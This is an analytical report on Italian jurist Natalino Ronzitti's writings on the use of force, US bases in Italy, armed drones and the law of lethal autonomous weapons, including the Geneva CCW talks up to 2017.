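# Natalino Ronzitti on international law, arms control and autonomous weapons

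## Ronzitti's career and his work on the use of force and armed drones

Natalino Ronzitti (born 1940) is an Italian international lawyer who writes on the use of force, the law of armed conflict and disarmament. He is emeritus professor at LUISS, a private university in Rome, and an adviser to the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a Rome foreign-policy think tank. In March 2018 he wrote a report for the Italian Parliament and Foreign Ministry, *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* ("Use and development of autonomous weapons"), about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. By then, states had spent several years in Geneva arguing over whether such weapons need their own treaty. The report is his main text on that question. He wrote it late in his career, after working mostly on older questions, such as when a state may use force abroad and what it may let an ally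 do from its territory.

Ronzitti taught at the University of Pisa and at the Naval Academy in Livorno before LUISS. His former students marked his seventieth year by inviting him to lecture on the ban on force. The programme for the event, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Divieto dell'uso della forza nelle relazioni internazionali* (2010), also lists teaching in Virginia, Paris, Alexandria, Moscow and at the Hague Academy of International Law. According to IAI's profile, *Natalino Ronzitti*, he advised Italy's foreign and defence ministries and was legal adviser to its mission to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva. He is a member of the Institut de droit international, a learned society that elects its members. A longer biography, in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Istituto Affari Internazionali*, adds that he was in the Italian delegation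 to the 1995 conference that extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and was an alternate arbitrator at a European court of conciliation for twelve years. He therefore knows arms-control diplomacy from working in it for Italy, whose part in the Geneva talks he later criticised.

The earliest of Ronzitti's main publications listed in the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Mr. Natalino Ronzitti* is a 1985 book on military rescues of nationals abroad and humanitarian intervention. Edited volumes on maritime terrorism, the Chemical Weapons Convention and air warfare followed. His textbook, *Diritto internazionale dei conflitti armati* (2021), first appeared in 1998 and is now in its seventh edition. Every edition has the same three parts, on the resort to force, the conduct of war, and disarmament.

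### The two branches of law

Ius ad bellum is the law on when a state may resort to force. Its core rule, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Charter makes two clear exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Governments have argued for further exceptions, which Ronzitti's textbook discusses after self-defence and Council authorisation: the consent of the state concerned, the protection of nationals abroad and humanitarian intervention. The textbook covers armed reprisals under a heading that describes them as prohibited.

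International humanitarian law, or ius in bello, governs how the parties fight in an armed conflict. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. A state defending itself lawfully may still commit a war crime, and a government may be guilty of aggression even if its invading army follows every rule on targeting. In written evidence on drones to a British parliamentary committee, Christof Heyns, Dapo Akande and colleagues said that an action lawful as self-defence under the UN Charter may still violate humanitarian law or human rights law, and that a breach of any of the three makes it unlawful.

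Two humanitarian law treaties matter for the rest of this report. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 as a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. It forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. It also requires precautions before an attack and requires states to check new weapons for legality. Italy is a party, while the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework with few rules of its own, to which states attach protocols that each restrict one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW.

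Ronzitti (2007) applied his own reading of Additional Protocol I to nuclear weapons in *Le basi americane in Italia*, a study he wrote for the Italian Parliament in June 2007, during a dispute over the enlargement of the American base at Vicenza. NATO states had declared on signing the Protocol that it did not apply to nuclear weapons, since a nuclear reprisal against a city would plainly violate it. Ronzitti considered this declaration a true reservation, whatever its label, and called the Italian version deliberately ambiguous. The International Court of Justice had held in 1996 that humanitarian law covers the use of nuclear weapons, and he concluded that Italy should withdraw the reservation. His conclusion goes somewhat further than the Court's opinion. The Court relied on customary rules, which bind states whether or not they have joined the Protocol, and expressly declined to decide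 whether the Protocol itself applies to nuclear weapons. A government could therefore accept the whole opinion and still keep its reservation to any rules the Protocol added to customary law.

### Self-defence and the American bases

The same study is the fullest guide to his views on force, though it approaches them through the practical question of what the United States is allowed to do from bases in Italy. It reproduces a list of eight such bases, including the naval air station at Sigonella, in Sicily.

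Ronzitti argues that the bases American forces use in Italy are Italian territory, with no diplomatic-style immunity from Italian sovereignty, and that the foreign force may be there only within the limits of Italy's consent. He adopts the view that the base agreements implement, between two countries, Article 3 of the NATO treaty, which asks all the allies to help one another build up their capacity for defence. Article 11 of the Italian Constitution also supports this defensive purpose, because it repudiates war as an instrument of aggression but leaves room for self-defence and for a defensive alliance. Strictly speaking, American forces should therefore use the bases only when a NATO member has suffered an armed attack.

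Ronzitti sets out the strict rule and immediately says that the actual use of the bases contradicts it. NATO's Washington Document of 1999, which is not legally binding, had endorsed missions outside collective defence, from peacekeeping to humanitarian intervention. In his opinion, peacekeeping needs no UN mandate if the state where it takes place agrees. Coercive action should have authorisation from the Security Council and then a decision by NATO's council, which acts by consensus. Italy has no duty to open its bases for any of these missions, and may close them if it considers the mission illegal.

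He is more reserved about the two most contested claims of those years. He asks whether humanitarian intervention is permissible without Security Council authorisation, as NATO had maintained over Kosovo, and how to judge the broader American notion of self-defence that people called preventive war. He answers neither question, but uses both to show that allies can agree that a mission must respect international law and still disagree about what the law allows.

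He is much firmer about force against non-state groups. He writes that it is "now recognised" that the armed attack which triggers self-defence can come from a terrorist group as well as a state. If such a group attacks a NATO member, Italy must not obstruct the use of the bases in response, even though this may expose Italy to retaliation.

That was a strong claim in 2007. Security Council resolutions after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had affirmed the right of self-defence, and most NATO governments read them as he did. But in its 2005 judgment in *Congo v. Uganda*, the International Court of Justice found no need to decide whether, and on what conditions, international law allows self-defence against attacks by irregular forces. Lee (2022) cites the case as further recognition of the right, but the words he quotes leave the question open. Ronzitti's sentence fairly describes what many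 governments had come to accept, but it claims more than the Court had. The study also does not address the harder question of whether a state attacked by a group abroad may strike that group without the host state's consent. The host may have done nothing wrong, or may be too weak to act. Lawyers mostly argue about this question in drone cases.

Ronzitti writes that uses of the bases outside the NATO treaty "should not be allowed", then notes that the Americans used Vicenza during the Iraq war, within limits, while Italy declared itself non-belligerent. He says a country with foreign bases has no other choice, because perfect neutrality would oblige it to intern the foreign troops. He sounds like a government adviser here, and it is hard to tell whether he thinks the practice broke the law or had relaxed it.

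A Council of Europe report alleged that American agents used the base at Aviano for extraordinary rendition, the seizure of suspects without legal process and their transfer to another country, where they faced torture. Ronzitti argues that Italian consent would not have made the flights lawful. A state normally cannot complain of an act it has consented to, but he holds that this principle does not apply here because the ban on torture is a peremptory norm, which no state can waive.

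### The bombing of Belgrade television

The strike he comments on most directly involved piloted aircraft. On 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state radio and television in Belgrade, killing sixteen people. Relatives of some of the dead sued Italy, and when the Italian courts declined to hear them, they went to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Markovic and Others v. Italy*, decided in December 2006, the Italian government denied all responsibility for the bombing. It argued that it had not known of the attack plans, that NATO's decision-making showed no Italian involvement in choosing the targets, and that the operations had in any case complied with humanitarian law.

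Ronzitti calls this defence "curious" in a footnote, and his reasons are in the surrounding text. He writes that the aircraft had taken off from Italian territory, where foreign forces may do only what Italy permits. No NATO member had been attacked, so Italy was free to refuse the use of its bases. NATO undertakes missions of this kind by consensus, so Italy had also agreed to the campaign. Ronzitti adds that when Italy does decide to take part, it must be fully informed of how the military operations will run. A government that pleads ignorance of the targets is therefore admitting that it did not meet this requirement.

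The best reply for the government comes from the law of state responsibility. Under Article 16 of the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of that act. Ignorance is therefore a defence, and a host state that asks fewer questions is less likely to be held responsible. Ronzitti's condition would remove that perverse incentive, but he cites no treaty or customary rule that imposes it. It is best read as advice to Parliament about what Italy ought to insist on. He also does not say whether the television station was a lawful target, which any claim of complicity would first have to address. The Strasbourg court did not decide that question either, because it ruled only on the relatives' right to bring their case, and found no violation.

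The basic agreement on the American bases, signed in 1954, had never been published when Ronzitti wrote his study of them. He accepts that the most sensitive clauses may stay secret, but argues that the framework must go through the normal parliamentary procedure and be published in the official gazette. In April 2026, a statement to the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house, still listed the agreement among the texts that govern the American presence. Ten years after the bases study, in *La legge italiana sulle missioni internazionali*, Ronzitti (2017) broadly approved of a law under which no Italian mission abroad can begin if Parliament refuses its approval.

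### Armed drones and Sigonella

Ronzitti appears to have published no separate study of armed drones or targeted killing, or at least none that is easy to find. (Drones fall outside the usual definition of autonomous weapons because a remote operator flies them.) He chaired a conference at Ferrara on the use of drones in armed conflict, but other speakers presented the papers, according to the programme (Università di Ferrara, *L'impiego dei droni nei conflitti armati*). Any account of what his 2007 principles imply for Sigonella is therefore an inference.

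ANSA's *Italy OKd 'armed U.S. drones take-off'* (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Italy had agreed in January 2016 to let armed American drones take off from a base on its territory against the Islamic State group in Libya, but only to protect American special forces there. Two years later *La Repubblica* and *The Intercept* reported that the United States had carried out about 500 drone strikes in Libya since 2011, most of them from Sigonella.

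Ronzitti's view that a non-state group can launch an armed attack would remove one objection to such strikes, but it would not be enough to justify them. Italy had to allow the strikes if they were a response to an attack on a NATO member. If they were part of some other American campaign, the United States needed a further agreement to use the bases, which Italy could refuse. The 2016 condition does not fit neatly into either case, because protecting soldiers on a raid is narrower than defending a state, and it does not settle what right the soldiers had to be in Libya.

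Italy would also find it harder to plead ignorance than it did over Belgrade. In *Il ruolo dell'Italia nella «guerra dei droni» statunitense*, Branca (2019) found that the agreements on Sigonella give Italy some oversight of American drone operations. She argues that Italy could therefore be complicit, under Article 16, in any strike that broke international law. Italian consent would not necessarily help. Ronzitti's argument about rendition might extend to killings that no law of war justifies, but he applied it only to torture and inhuman treatment.

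The American war against Iran in 2026 again raised the question of what the bases are for. Italian newspapers reported in March that Rome had barred American aircraft from its bases, but L'Indipendente's *Cosa sappiamo del presunto divieto all'uso della base di Sigonella* (2026) pointed out that the refusal concerned a single bombing operation. L'Indipendente's *L'Italia continua a fornire supporto logistico alla guerra statunitense all'Iran* (2026) reported that by July the defence minister had confirmed 518 "non-kinetic" flights from Italian bases, meaning flights that release no weapons, and that opposition members of parliament said Triton reconnaissance drones were again leaving Sigonella. The government distinguishes between flights that strike and flights that do not. Ronzitti's 2007 test depends instead on the purpose of the mission, and a surveillance drone can serve a war outside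 the alliance just as an armed one can. However, he had accepted much the same compromise for Vicenza during the war in Iraq.

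## Which weapons are autonomous, and when the laws of war permit them

In *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome*, Ronzitti (2018) asks how the law should treat weapons that attack without a person deciding to fire at that moment. Drones that take off from Sigonella are different because a pilot still decides when to fire. Ronzitti calls a definition of autonomous weapons indispensable for regulating them, though he concedes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon. He reproduces three definitions, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the US Defense Department and the campaign group Human Rights Watch, but does not write his own.

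### Three definitions

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one "with autonomy in its critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. A weapon that does all this and then uses force without human intervention is autonomous, even if a crew steers and maintains it.

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The directive expressly includes human-supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to fire. Ronzitti translates "human-supervised" as *controllati dall'uomo*, which a reader could easily take to mean "controlled by people". He gives the English in a footnote, but his main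 text makes the American definition look narrower than it is.

Human Rights Watch classifies weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" uses force only on command. One with a human "on the loop" selects targets and fires, supervised by an operator who can override it. One with the human "out of the loop" operates without any human input. Ronzitti reports that only the last group counts as autonomous, but Human Rights Watch's 2012 report also counted on-the-loop weapons whose supervision was too limited to be meaningful.

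Ronzitti finds that people dispute every element these definitions share. "Autonomy" can mean an independent decision or the process by which the machine reaches one. Experts disagree over whether "selection" means picking a single target or working through a list and planning the attacks, though selection and attack ought to be less controversial. He takes his definition of "attack" from Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, which covers acts of violence against the adversary in offence or in defence, so firing a purely defensive gun still counts as an attack. "Without human intervention" is the most troublesome phrase. Some take it to mean no human involvement, others no significant human control. Hardly any weapon meets the first reading, since somebody always has to switch it on, while the second could cover much existing equipment.

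### The ship's gun and the malware

Ronzitti does not count existing devices as autonomous weapons if they depend on an operator "during use or at least at the initial stage", which excludes drones. He excludes mines because they explode on contact and cannot select a target, and because treaties already regulate them. (The first reason fits simple mines better than the many naval mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise.) He also excludes the guns that protect warships from missiles, following a study published by the US Naval War College. The crew programs and starts these guns, which then select and engage targets unaided. He says 45 countries have them, and his examples include the American Phalanx and the Italian Dardo.

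The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun and a warship's last defence against an incoming missile. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its software checks whether an object's speed and course fit an attack, and the gun tracks the object and fires, all within seconds. The operator can stop the gun but does not approve each engagement. The Dardo works in much the same way.

Ronzitti does not count the Phalanx gun as autonomous, but two of the three definitions he reports cover it, and the third may. Under the ICRC definition it is autonomous because nobody intervenes between detection and firing. The American definition covers it as a human-supervised weapon. Human Rights Watch would class it as a human-on-the-loop weapon. As Ronzitti reports it, the Human Rights Watch definition excludes such weapons unless the operator has too little time to supervise them meaningfully.

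He might answer that the gun is automatic rather than autonomous. He says autonomous weapons should be distinguished from "highly automated" ones, whose algorithms let them respond to a threat and act independently once deployed. But he admits that nobody has fully worked out the distinction, and it is hard to see from his description what an autonomous weapon would do differently. He also notes, citing a UN study, that a crew can run the Patriot air-defence system manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically. Under the American definition, changing the mode could therefore turn the same launcher into an autonomous weapon.

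Malware is a harder case for Ronzitti. He accepts that an autonomous weapon could be software that, once installed, finds and attacks an enemy system without further direction. It might disable a missile defence or the controls of a dam. But somebody has to write and install the malware, just as somebody has to program and start the gun. If dependence on a person at the initial stage rules out the gun, it ought to rule out the malware. One could reply that the gun's crew can still cease fire, while malware inside an enemy network may be impossible to recall. That distinction is reasonable, but Ronzitti doesn't make it, and the United States expressly rejects it in its definition. The United States is also inconsistent here, since by his account it considers its definition irrelevant to cyber operations.

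In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) better explain what the gun and the malware have in common. In both, something in the surroundings triggers the force, and the user may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when. They also drop the word "lethal", arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon. Ronzitti keeps the word because the Geneva talks use it.

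### Whether such weapons exist

Ronzitti says that whether autonomous weapons exist depends on the definition, and that under a restrictive definition there are none. He attributes this position to France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Human Rights Watch, and describes the Dutch and the Swiss as more open. Italy also told the Geneva experts in 2016 that no such weapons existed. The American position is the hardest to understand, because the US Navy has used the Phalanx since 1980 and the Pentagon's definition covers it.

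The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a reissue of the directive, keeps the old definition almost word for word but changes "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against missiles are exempt, which implies that the Pentagon counts them as autonomous weapons.

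That text may change soon. According to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, to be completed within 90 days, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The update was due in early September, but the 2023 version is still the latest one that is easy to find.

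The best-known report of an autonomous weapon in combat comes from Libya. *Droni killer* (2021), an article from the think tank Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, quotes a UN report on the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that was used against General Khalifa Haftar's forces and programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The article concludes that autonomous weapons had killed people for the first time, but the passage it quotes describes how the drones were programmed and doesn't establish whether one of them chose and killed a person while operating without that link.

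The war in Ukraine has produced many more borderline cases. Both sides use drones whose software can keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the radio link. If a pilot selected the target first, the American directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous. Whether the weapon used in a particular strike was autonomous therefore depends on who or what chose the target, and armies seldom publish that.

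The Pentagon is now setting up a command for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials had received deadlines for establishing it, which the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier. The new command suggests that such weapons exist, but it does not prove that any given weapon works without people. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department has said little about which weapons it has put through the directive.

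The claim that there were no autonomous weapons was therefore already wrong in 2018 under either the ICRC's definition or the Pentagon's. A government can still make that claim only if it defines autonomous weapons as machines beyond all human supervision. It is free to do so because international forums still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress.

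### Distinction and the argument from precision

Ronzitti assesses autonomous weapons under ius in bello, starting with distinction and proportionality. He thinks distinction is probably the more critical. Designers must program the weapon to tell military targets from civilian ones. They must also give it a way to break off an attack if a supposed military target turns out to be civilian. He considers this "highly problematic, if not impossible" without human intervention.

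The second requirement resembles a rule in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which he does not cite here. The rule obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Asser Institute's *New book chapter autonomous weapons* summarises an argument against requiring the weapon itself to be able to do this. According to that argument, examining whether weapons can comply with the law treats them like people, when the law is about the conduct of the armed forces that deploy them. On this view, a commander may lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians, provided there are none where it will operate. A ship's gun firing at missiles on an empty sea comes close to meeting that condition.

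This objection limits Ronzitti's doubt but does not remove it. In a town, somebody or something has to tell people apart. Pertile (2026), in *L'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nei conflitti armati contemporanei*, writes that this can involve, for example, judging whether an offer of surrender is genuine, or sparing a fighter who has not surrendered but can no longer do harm. He adds that predicting when such cases will arise in war is extremely difficult. A commander therefore cannot simply restrict the machine to easy cases.

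The United States had argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than others, because they are precise and can destroy themselves. Ronzitti reports this much later in his text, among the positions of states, and never sets it against his own doubt. The two are compatible up to a point. Precision means hitting what the weapon aims at, while distinction also requires aiming at the right thing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Greater accuracy would not have saved them. (Nor did the human operators, which should worry anyone who thinks that a person at the console is enough.)

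Self-destruction is more useful to the American case, since a weapon that someone can abort in flight partly meets Ronzitti's second requirement, though someone still has to notice the mistake in time. The strongest version of the argument compares machines with soldiers, who panic and take revenge. Pertile accepts that responding without emotion may help in clear cases but doubts that it means better judgement in hard ones. Nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon can tell fighters from civilians in a crowded town more reliably than trained soldiers can. Until someone does, Ronzitti's doubt seems more convincing for crowded towns, and the American argument is stronger at sea or against incoming missiles.

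Ronzitti's definition also leaves out decision-support systems, which suggest targets to a human. Pertile attributes many of the most serious legal problems in present-day targeting to these systems. If they suggest too many targets too quickly, the person approving the targets has no effective control. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions, because a human formally makes the choice.

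### Proportionality

Ronzitti writes that the violence used in war must be commensurate with what is necessary to destroy the adversary's resistance. His sentence does not mention civilians and is closer to military necessity than to the rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

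Suppose an enemy command post occupies the ground floor of a block of flats, and the smallest bomb able to destroy it would also kill thirty residents. The attack seems lawful under Ronzitti's wording, because a smaller bomb would not work. But Article 51 also requires the commander to ask whether destroying the post is worth thirty lives, and he may have to call off the attack. If the target is instead a tank alone in the desert, a bomb far larger than necessary might fail Ronzitti's test but raise no problem under Article 51.

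The difference matters for an autonomous weapon. An engineer can calculate how much explosive will destroy a given structure, but Article 51 requires comparing civilian lives with a military advantage that changes during the battle, and the two have no common unit. Ronzitti thought distinction was the harder principle for a machine to apply, but his loose wording may have made proportionality look easier than it is. He knows the treaty rule, since his textbook treats proportionality together with precautions in attack and covers military necessity in a separate section. The sentence was probably a simplification for members of parliament.

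### Legal review and the Martens clause

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Ronzitti considers autonomous weapons new and therefore subject to this review. He reports, without taking a position, that some regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind the United States even though it is not a party to the Protocol. He observes that the United States carries out such reviews, while some parties do not.

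In Ronzitti's own view, the reviewers must consider every relevant rule of humanitarian law. Some participants in the debate had emphasized Article 35(2), which prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, but he thinks this rule only adds to the others. He is surely right, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fired it, so unnecessary suffering has little to do with autonomy.

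Ronzitti does not discuss how to review a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict. Boulanin and colleagues do, and they conclude that it would most likely be unlawful to use a weapon if nobody can sufficiently foresee its operation and effects. Foreseeing these would be especially hard for software that learns from data, since its users may be unable to explain why it classified something as a target. An update could also change the weapon after reviewers have approved it.

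If states never agree on specific rules, they still have the Martens clause, which Ronzitti quotes from the Hague Convention of 1907. In cases that no treaty covers, it leaves people under the protection of established custom, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions offends both humanity and conscience. Ronzitti questions whether such a general clause can fill the gap.

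The International Court of Justice was more confident in the Martens Clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, calling it an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. But the Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. If the clause could not settle that question, it is unlikely to settle the legal status of a drone. Governments would also disagree about what the public conscience requires. The clause is useful for rebutting the claim that anything not forbidden by treaty is lawful, and Ronzitti is right not to rely on it for more.

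Only a few states are likely to have autonomous weapons, so most conflicts in which they appear would be asymmetric. Ronzitti concludes that this does not make their use unlawful. The laws of war apply equally to both sides but do not require them to have the same equipment, so a state may use autonomous weapons against an enemy that has none if it otherwise obeys the law.

### Who answers for a crime

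Ronzitti is sure that a state that uses an autonomous weapon in breach of the laws of war is internationally responsible and must make reparation, including compensation. Criminal responsibility is separate, because a court can only punish a person, and he raises several questions about it without answering them. He asks whether the manufacturer can be liable, or whether liability should fall on those who planned the weapon's use, among whom he includes the person who coded the algorithms. He also asks about the operator who pressed the button, and who answers for a malfunction or a programming error.

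Even the part he is sure of needs a qualification, because an attack on civilians does not always breach the law, as Mauri (2023) points out in *Chi uccide paga* ("Whoever kills pays"). If the attackers took the required precautions and made an honest and reasonable mistake, there may be no breach and so nothing for the state to repair. The Pentagon described its drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed civilians, as an honest mistake of this kind. Mauri argues that victims could be left without reparation if an autonomous weapon hits a civilian although it had no defect and everyone involved was careful. He suggests liability without fault, on the model of the 1972 convention that makes states pay for damage on Earth from their space objects. States would have to agree to this, and those with the most advanced weapons would have the least reason to do so.

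Pertile gives an answer on individual responsibility that Ronzitti did not. Artificial intelligence cannot itself bear responsibility. The state bears it first, followed by the people who designed, authorised or used the system or failed to control it, where the applicable law provides for this. These people can be responsible because the legally important choices begin long before the attack, when someone selects the data, sets the threshold for an alert or decides that the system is reliable enough to use.

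This means that nearly everyone on Ronzitti's list could be prosecuted, but it does not make any of them easy to convict. The Statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and a programmer who made a careless error years earlier had neither. Pertile acknowledges that a court may struggle to establish who knew what, who had effective control and who could have stopped the process. He proposes keeping the whole process traceable and under human control. The commander who knowingly sends an unsuitable weapon into a crowded town is an easier case, and Mauri sees no gap there.

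Ronzitti does not seem to have returned to these questions in his textbook. The seventh edition of *Diritto internazionale dei conflitti armati* is the only one since the 2018 report, and it covers the law up to early 2021. According to its preface, it makes short additions on ius in bello, but the table of contents lists a section on nuclear weapons and none on autonomous ones. The sections on means of combat and prohibited weapons are the same length as in the sixth edition, so any new passage there must be brief.

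## The Geneva talks as he described them, and what followed

Ronzitti described two kinds of meeting in the Geneva talks, which had gone on for four years by the time he wrote. At the informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016, independent experts explained the subject to diplomats. Government delegations could ask questions and make official statements, but the meetings could not decide anything. Members of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017, express their governments' opinions, or at least their general direction. Ronzitti therefore found the GGE more revealing, since a government may use the same arguments later in a treaty negotiation. He thought the creation of the GGE had started the "preliminaries" of a negotiation, though he would not predict that one would follow.

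He draws the distinction a little too sharply. Governments had already stated their positions at the informal meetings, and by his own account panels of experts were still central to the 2017 session. The biggest change was that the GGE could adopt conclusions by consensus in the governments' own names. The informal meetings had produced reports for the CCW's member states to consider, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

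Ronzitti also repeatedly says, wrongly, that these meetings belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, where he had once advised the Italian mission. They took place under the CCW, which is separate. The Conference has 65 members and its own agenda, while the CCW's meetings are for the states that have joined that treaty, now 128. The decision to create the GGE is in the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), a CCW document, and Ronzitti himself credits that conference with the decision. The confusion is understandable, because the same ambassadors often represent their countries in both bodies.

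Ronzitti dates the GGE's first session to 15–17 November 2017. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Future of Warfare* (Iaria 2017), written for the same institute three months earlier, gives the correct dates, 13 to 17 November. It also names Venezuela as the country that filed a paper for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. Ronzitti names Bolivia, perhaps because Venezuela's official name is the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela.

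### What the 2017 session settled

According to Ronzitti, the informal meetings produced agreement that any limits on autonomous weapons should not harm civilian uses of artificial intelligence, and that any development of the weapons must respect humanitarian law. Experts also raised the question of the responsibility of programmers, manufacturers and subordinates, but it received no adequate answer.

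The GGE's conclusions of November 2017 went somewhat further. The governments agreed that the CCW was the right forum for discussing LAWS, because states can add protocols as weapons change and the treaty balances humanitarian concerns against military necessity. They agreed that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, including future ones, and that states are responsible for any weapon they use in an armed conflict. States must also ensure accountability for lethal force, so the group had to examine the human element in the use of LAWS. It was also to keep the technology under review and study further how people and machines interact.

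Ronzitti wrote that these points had "a clear methodological character" and that this could not have been otherwise. The session produced no definition and reached no conclusion on whether such weapons existed or on the problems of international responsibility. He still considered the points essential for working out whether the time was ripe for a treaty.

His assessment is mostly fair. The conclusion about humanitarian law concerns substance, but it required no concessions because governments already accepted it. The conclusion on state responsibility matters a little more than he allows, because it prevents a government from blaming the machine. It does not help with the harder question he had raised about which individuals a court could punish.

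### The positions he reports

Several governments had filed working papers for the session, and Ronzitti summarises each one. The table also includes the positions he reports for Italy, the European Union and the campaigners.

| State or body | View of the weapons | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | They do not exist yet, and the lack of a definition could cause confusion | To continue the informal meetings, though it did not block the GGE; more work on autonomy, human control and predictability |
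| United States | They do not exist yet; a working definition would be no guide to applying the law | Legal review and compliance with the existing laws of war |
| Non-Aligned Movement | States should discuss definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Talks covering ethics, responsibility and the risk of an arms race, and a legally binding instrument |
| Belgium | Only weapons with total autonomy over lethal effects, which nobody can control or switch off once they are operating, and whose effects are at least partly unpredictable | Very restrictive criteria for the definition |
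| Switzerland | Systems that partly or wholly replace a human in tasks governed by humanitarian law, especially targeting | A working definition, legal review and clear responsibility |
| Netherlands | Weapons that select and engage targets matching set criteria, after a human deploys them knowing that nobody can stop the attack | No weapons without meaningful human control, but no moratorium either, for fear of harming civilian technology |
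| France and Germany | The technology does not exist yet, so legal rules are premature | A political declaration that humans take the final decision and keep control during use |
| Italy | They do not exist yet | Rules based on meaningful human control; a complete ban would be premature |
| Council of the EU | No view on the substance | A GGE, and regulation under international law |
| European Parliament | Fully autonomous weapons can strike without human intervention | A ban on developing, producing and using them (2014) |
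| NGOs coordinated by Human Rights Watch | A definition is already available, and existing law is not enough | A new CCW protocol banning their development |

Belgium and Switzerland were both trying to help the talks progress, but their definitions cover very different things. The Swiss definition could include a lot of equipment already in service, because it requires only partial replacement of a human. The Belgian definition covers a weapon that its owner can neither control nor fully predict. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would be easy and would change very little.

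The most common argument against negotiating was that nobody can regulate a weapon that does not exist. Iaria calls this weak, because in 1995 the CCW states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. He is right about the principle, but the lasers were easier to describe because a single intended effect, permanent blindness, identifies them. Autonomous weapons have no such identifying effect, so the governments that objected to the lack of a definition had a better case than those that argued the weapons did not exist.

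### His criticism of Italy and the EU

Ronzitti calls the EU's position generic, "practically a non-position". He means mainly the Council, where the member governments sit. It had welcomed the informal meetings and supported the creation of a GGE, but said little about the weapons beyond the fact that international law must govern them. Only the Parliament had clearly opposed them, in one paragraph of a resolution on drones. (It made the same demand at greater length in September 2018, when it called for negotiations on a binding ban.)

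Italy had followed the EU's line while its ministries consulted each other and the industries concerned. Ronzitti complained that Italy had filed no working paper, although other EU members had, and that no Italian sat on the expert panels in 2017. Italy had also missed conferences on the subject at the US Naval War College and at Chatham House, a London think tank, in 2016. He wanted Italy to participate more actively and considered an Italian doctrine on autonomous weapons vitally important, given the country's research in robotics and artificial intelligence. He thought experts from the ministries, including Defence, should draft it, and he wanted industry involved so that the debate about weapons would not hinder civilian robotics.

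Ronzitti criticizes Italy's absence more than any policy, and he does not say what the doctrine should contain. On most of the questions Italy would have to answer, such as how much human control is enough, he reports other people's views without choosing between them.

He also suggested that Parliament could press the government by building on a motion of 6 December 2017. By his account, the Chamber of Deputies approved this motion, by Maria Chiara Carrozza and other deputies, which called for an international moratorium on developing autonomous weapons and a ban on developing and selling them in Italy. A group of Italian disarmament organisations gave a different account in a seminar programme, USPID's *Killer robots* (2018). They wrote that the Chamber had rejected a motion by Stefano Quintarelli for a ban that month and had voted instead for "rather generic" texts. Both accounts could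 be true if the Chamber approved a weakened form of Carrozza's motion and Ronzitti described the original. Either way, the vote probably committed the government to less than he suggests.

USPID also describes Italy as less favourable to regulation than Ronzitti does. He reports that in 2016 Italy supported rules based on human control. According to the disarmament groups, Italy had said that a ban or any other general limit would be premature and that existing law was enough to judge each weapon case by case.

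### From guiding principles to a rolling text

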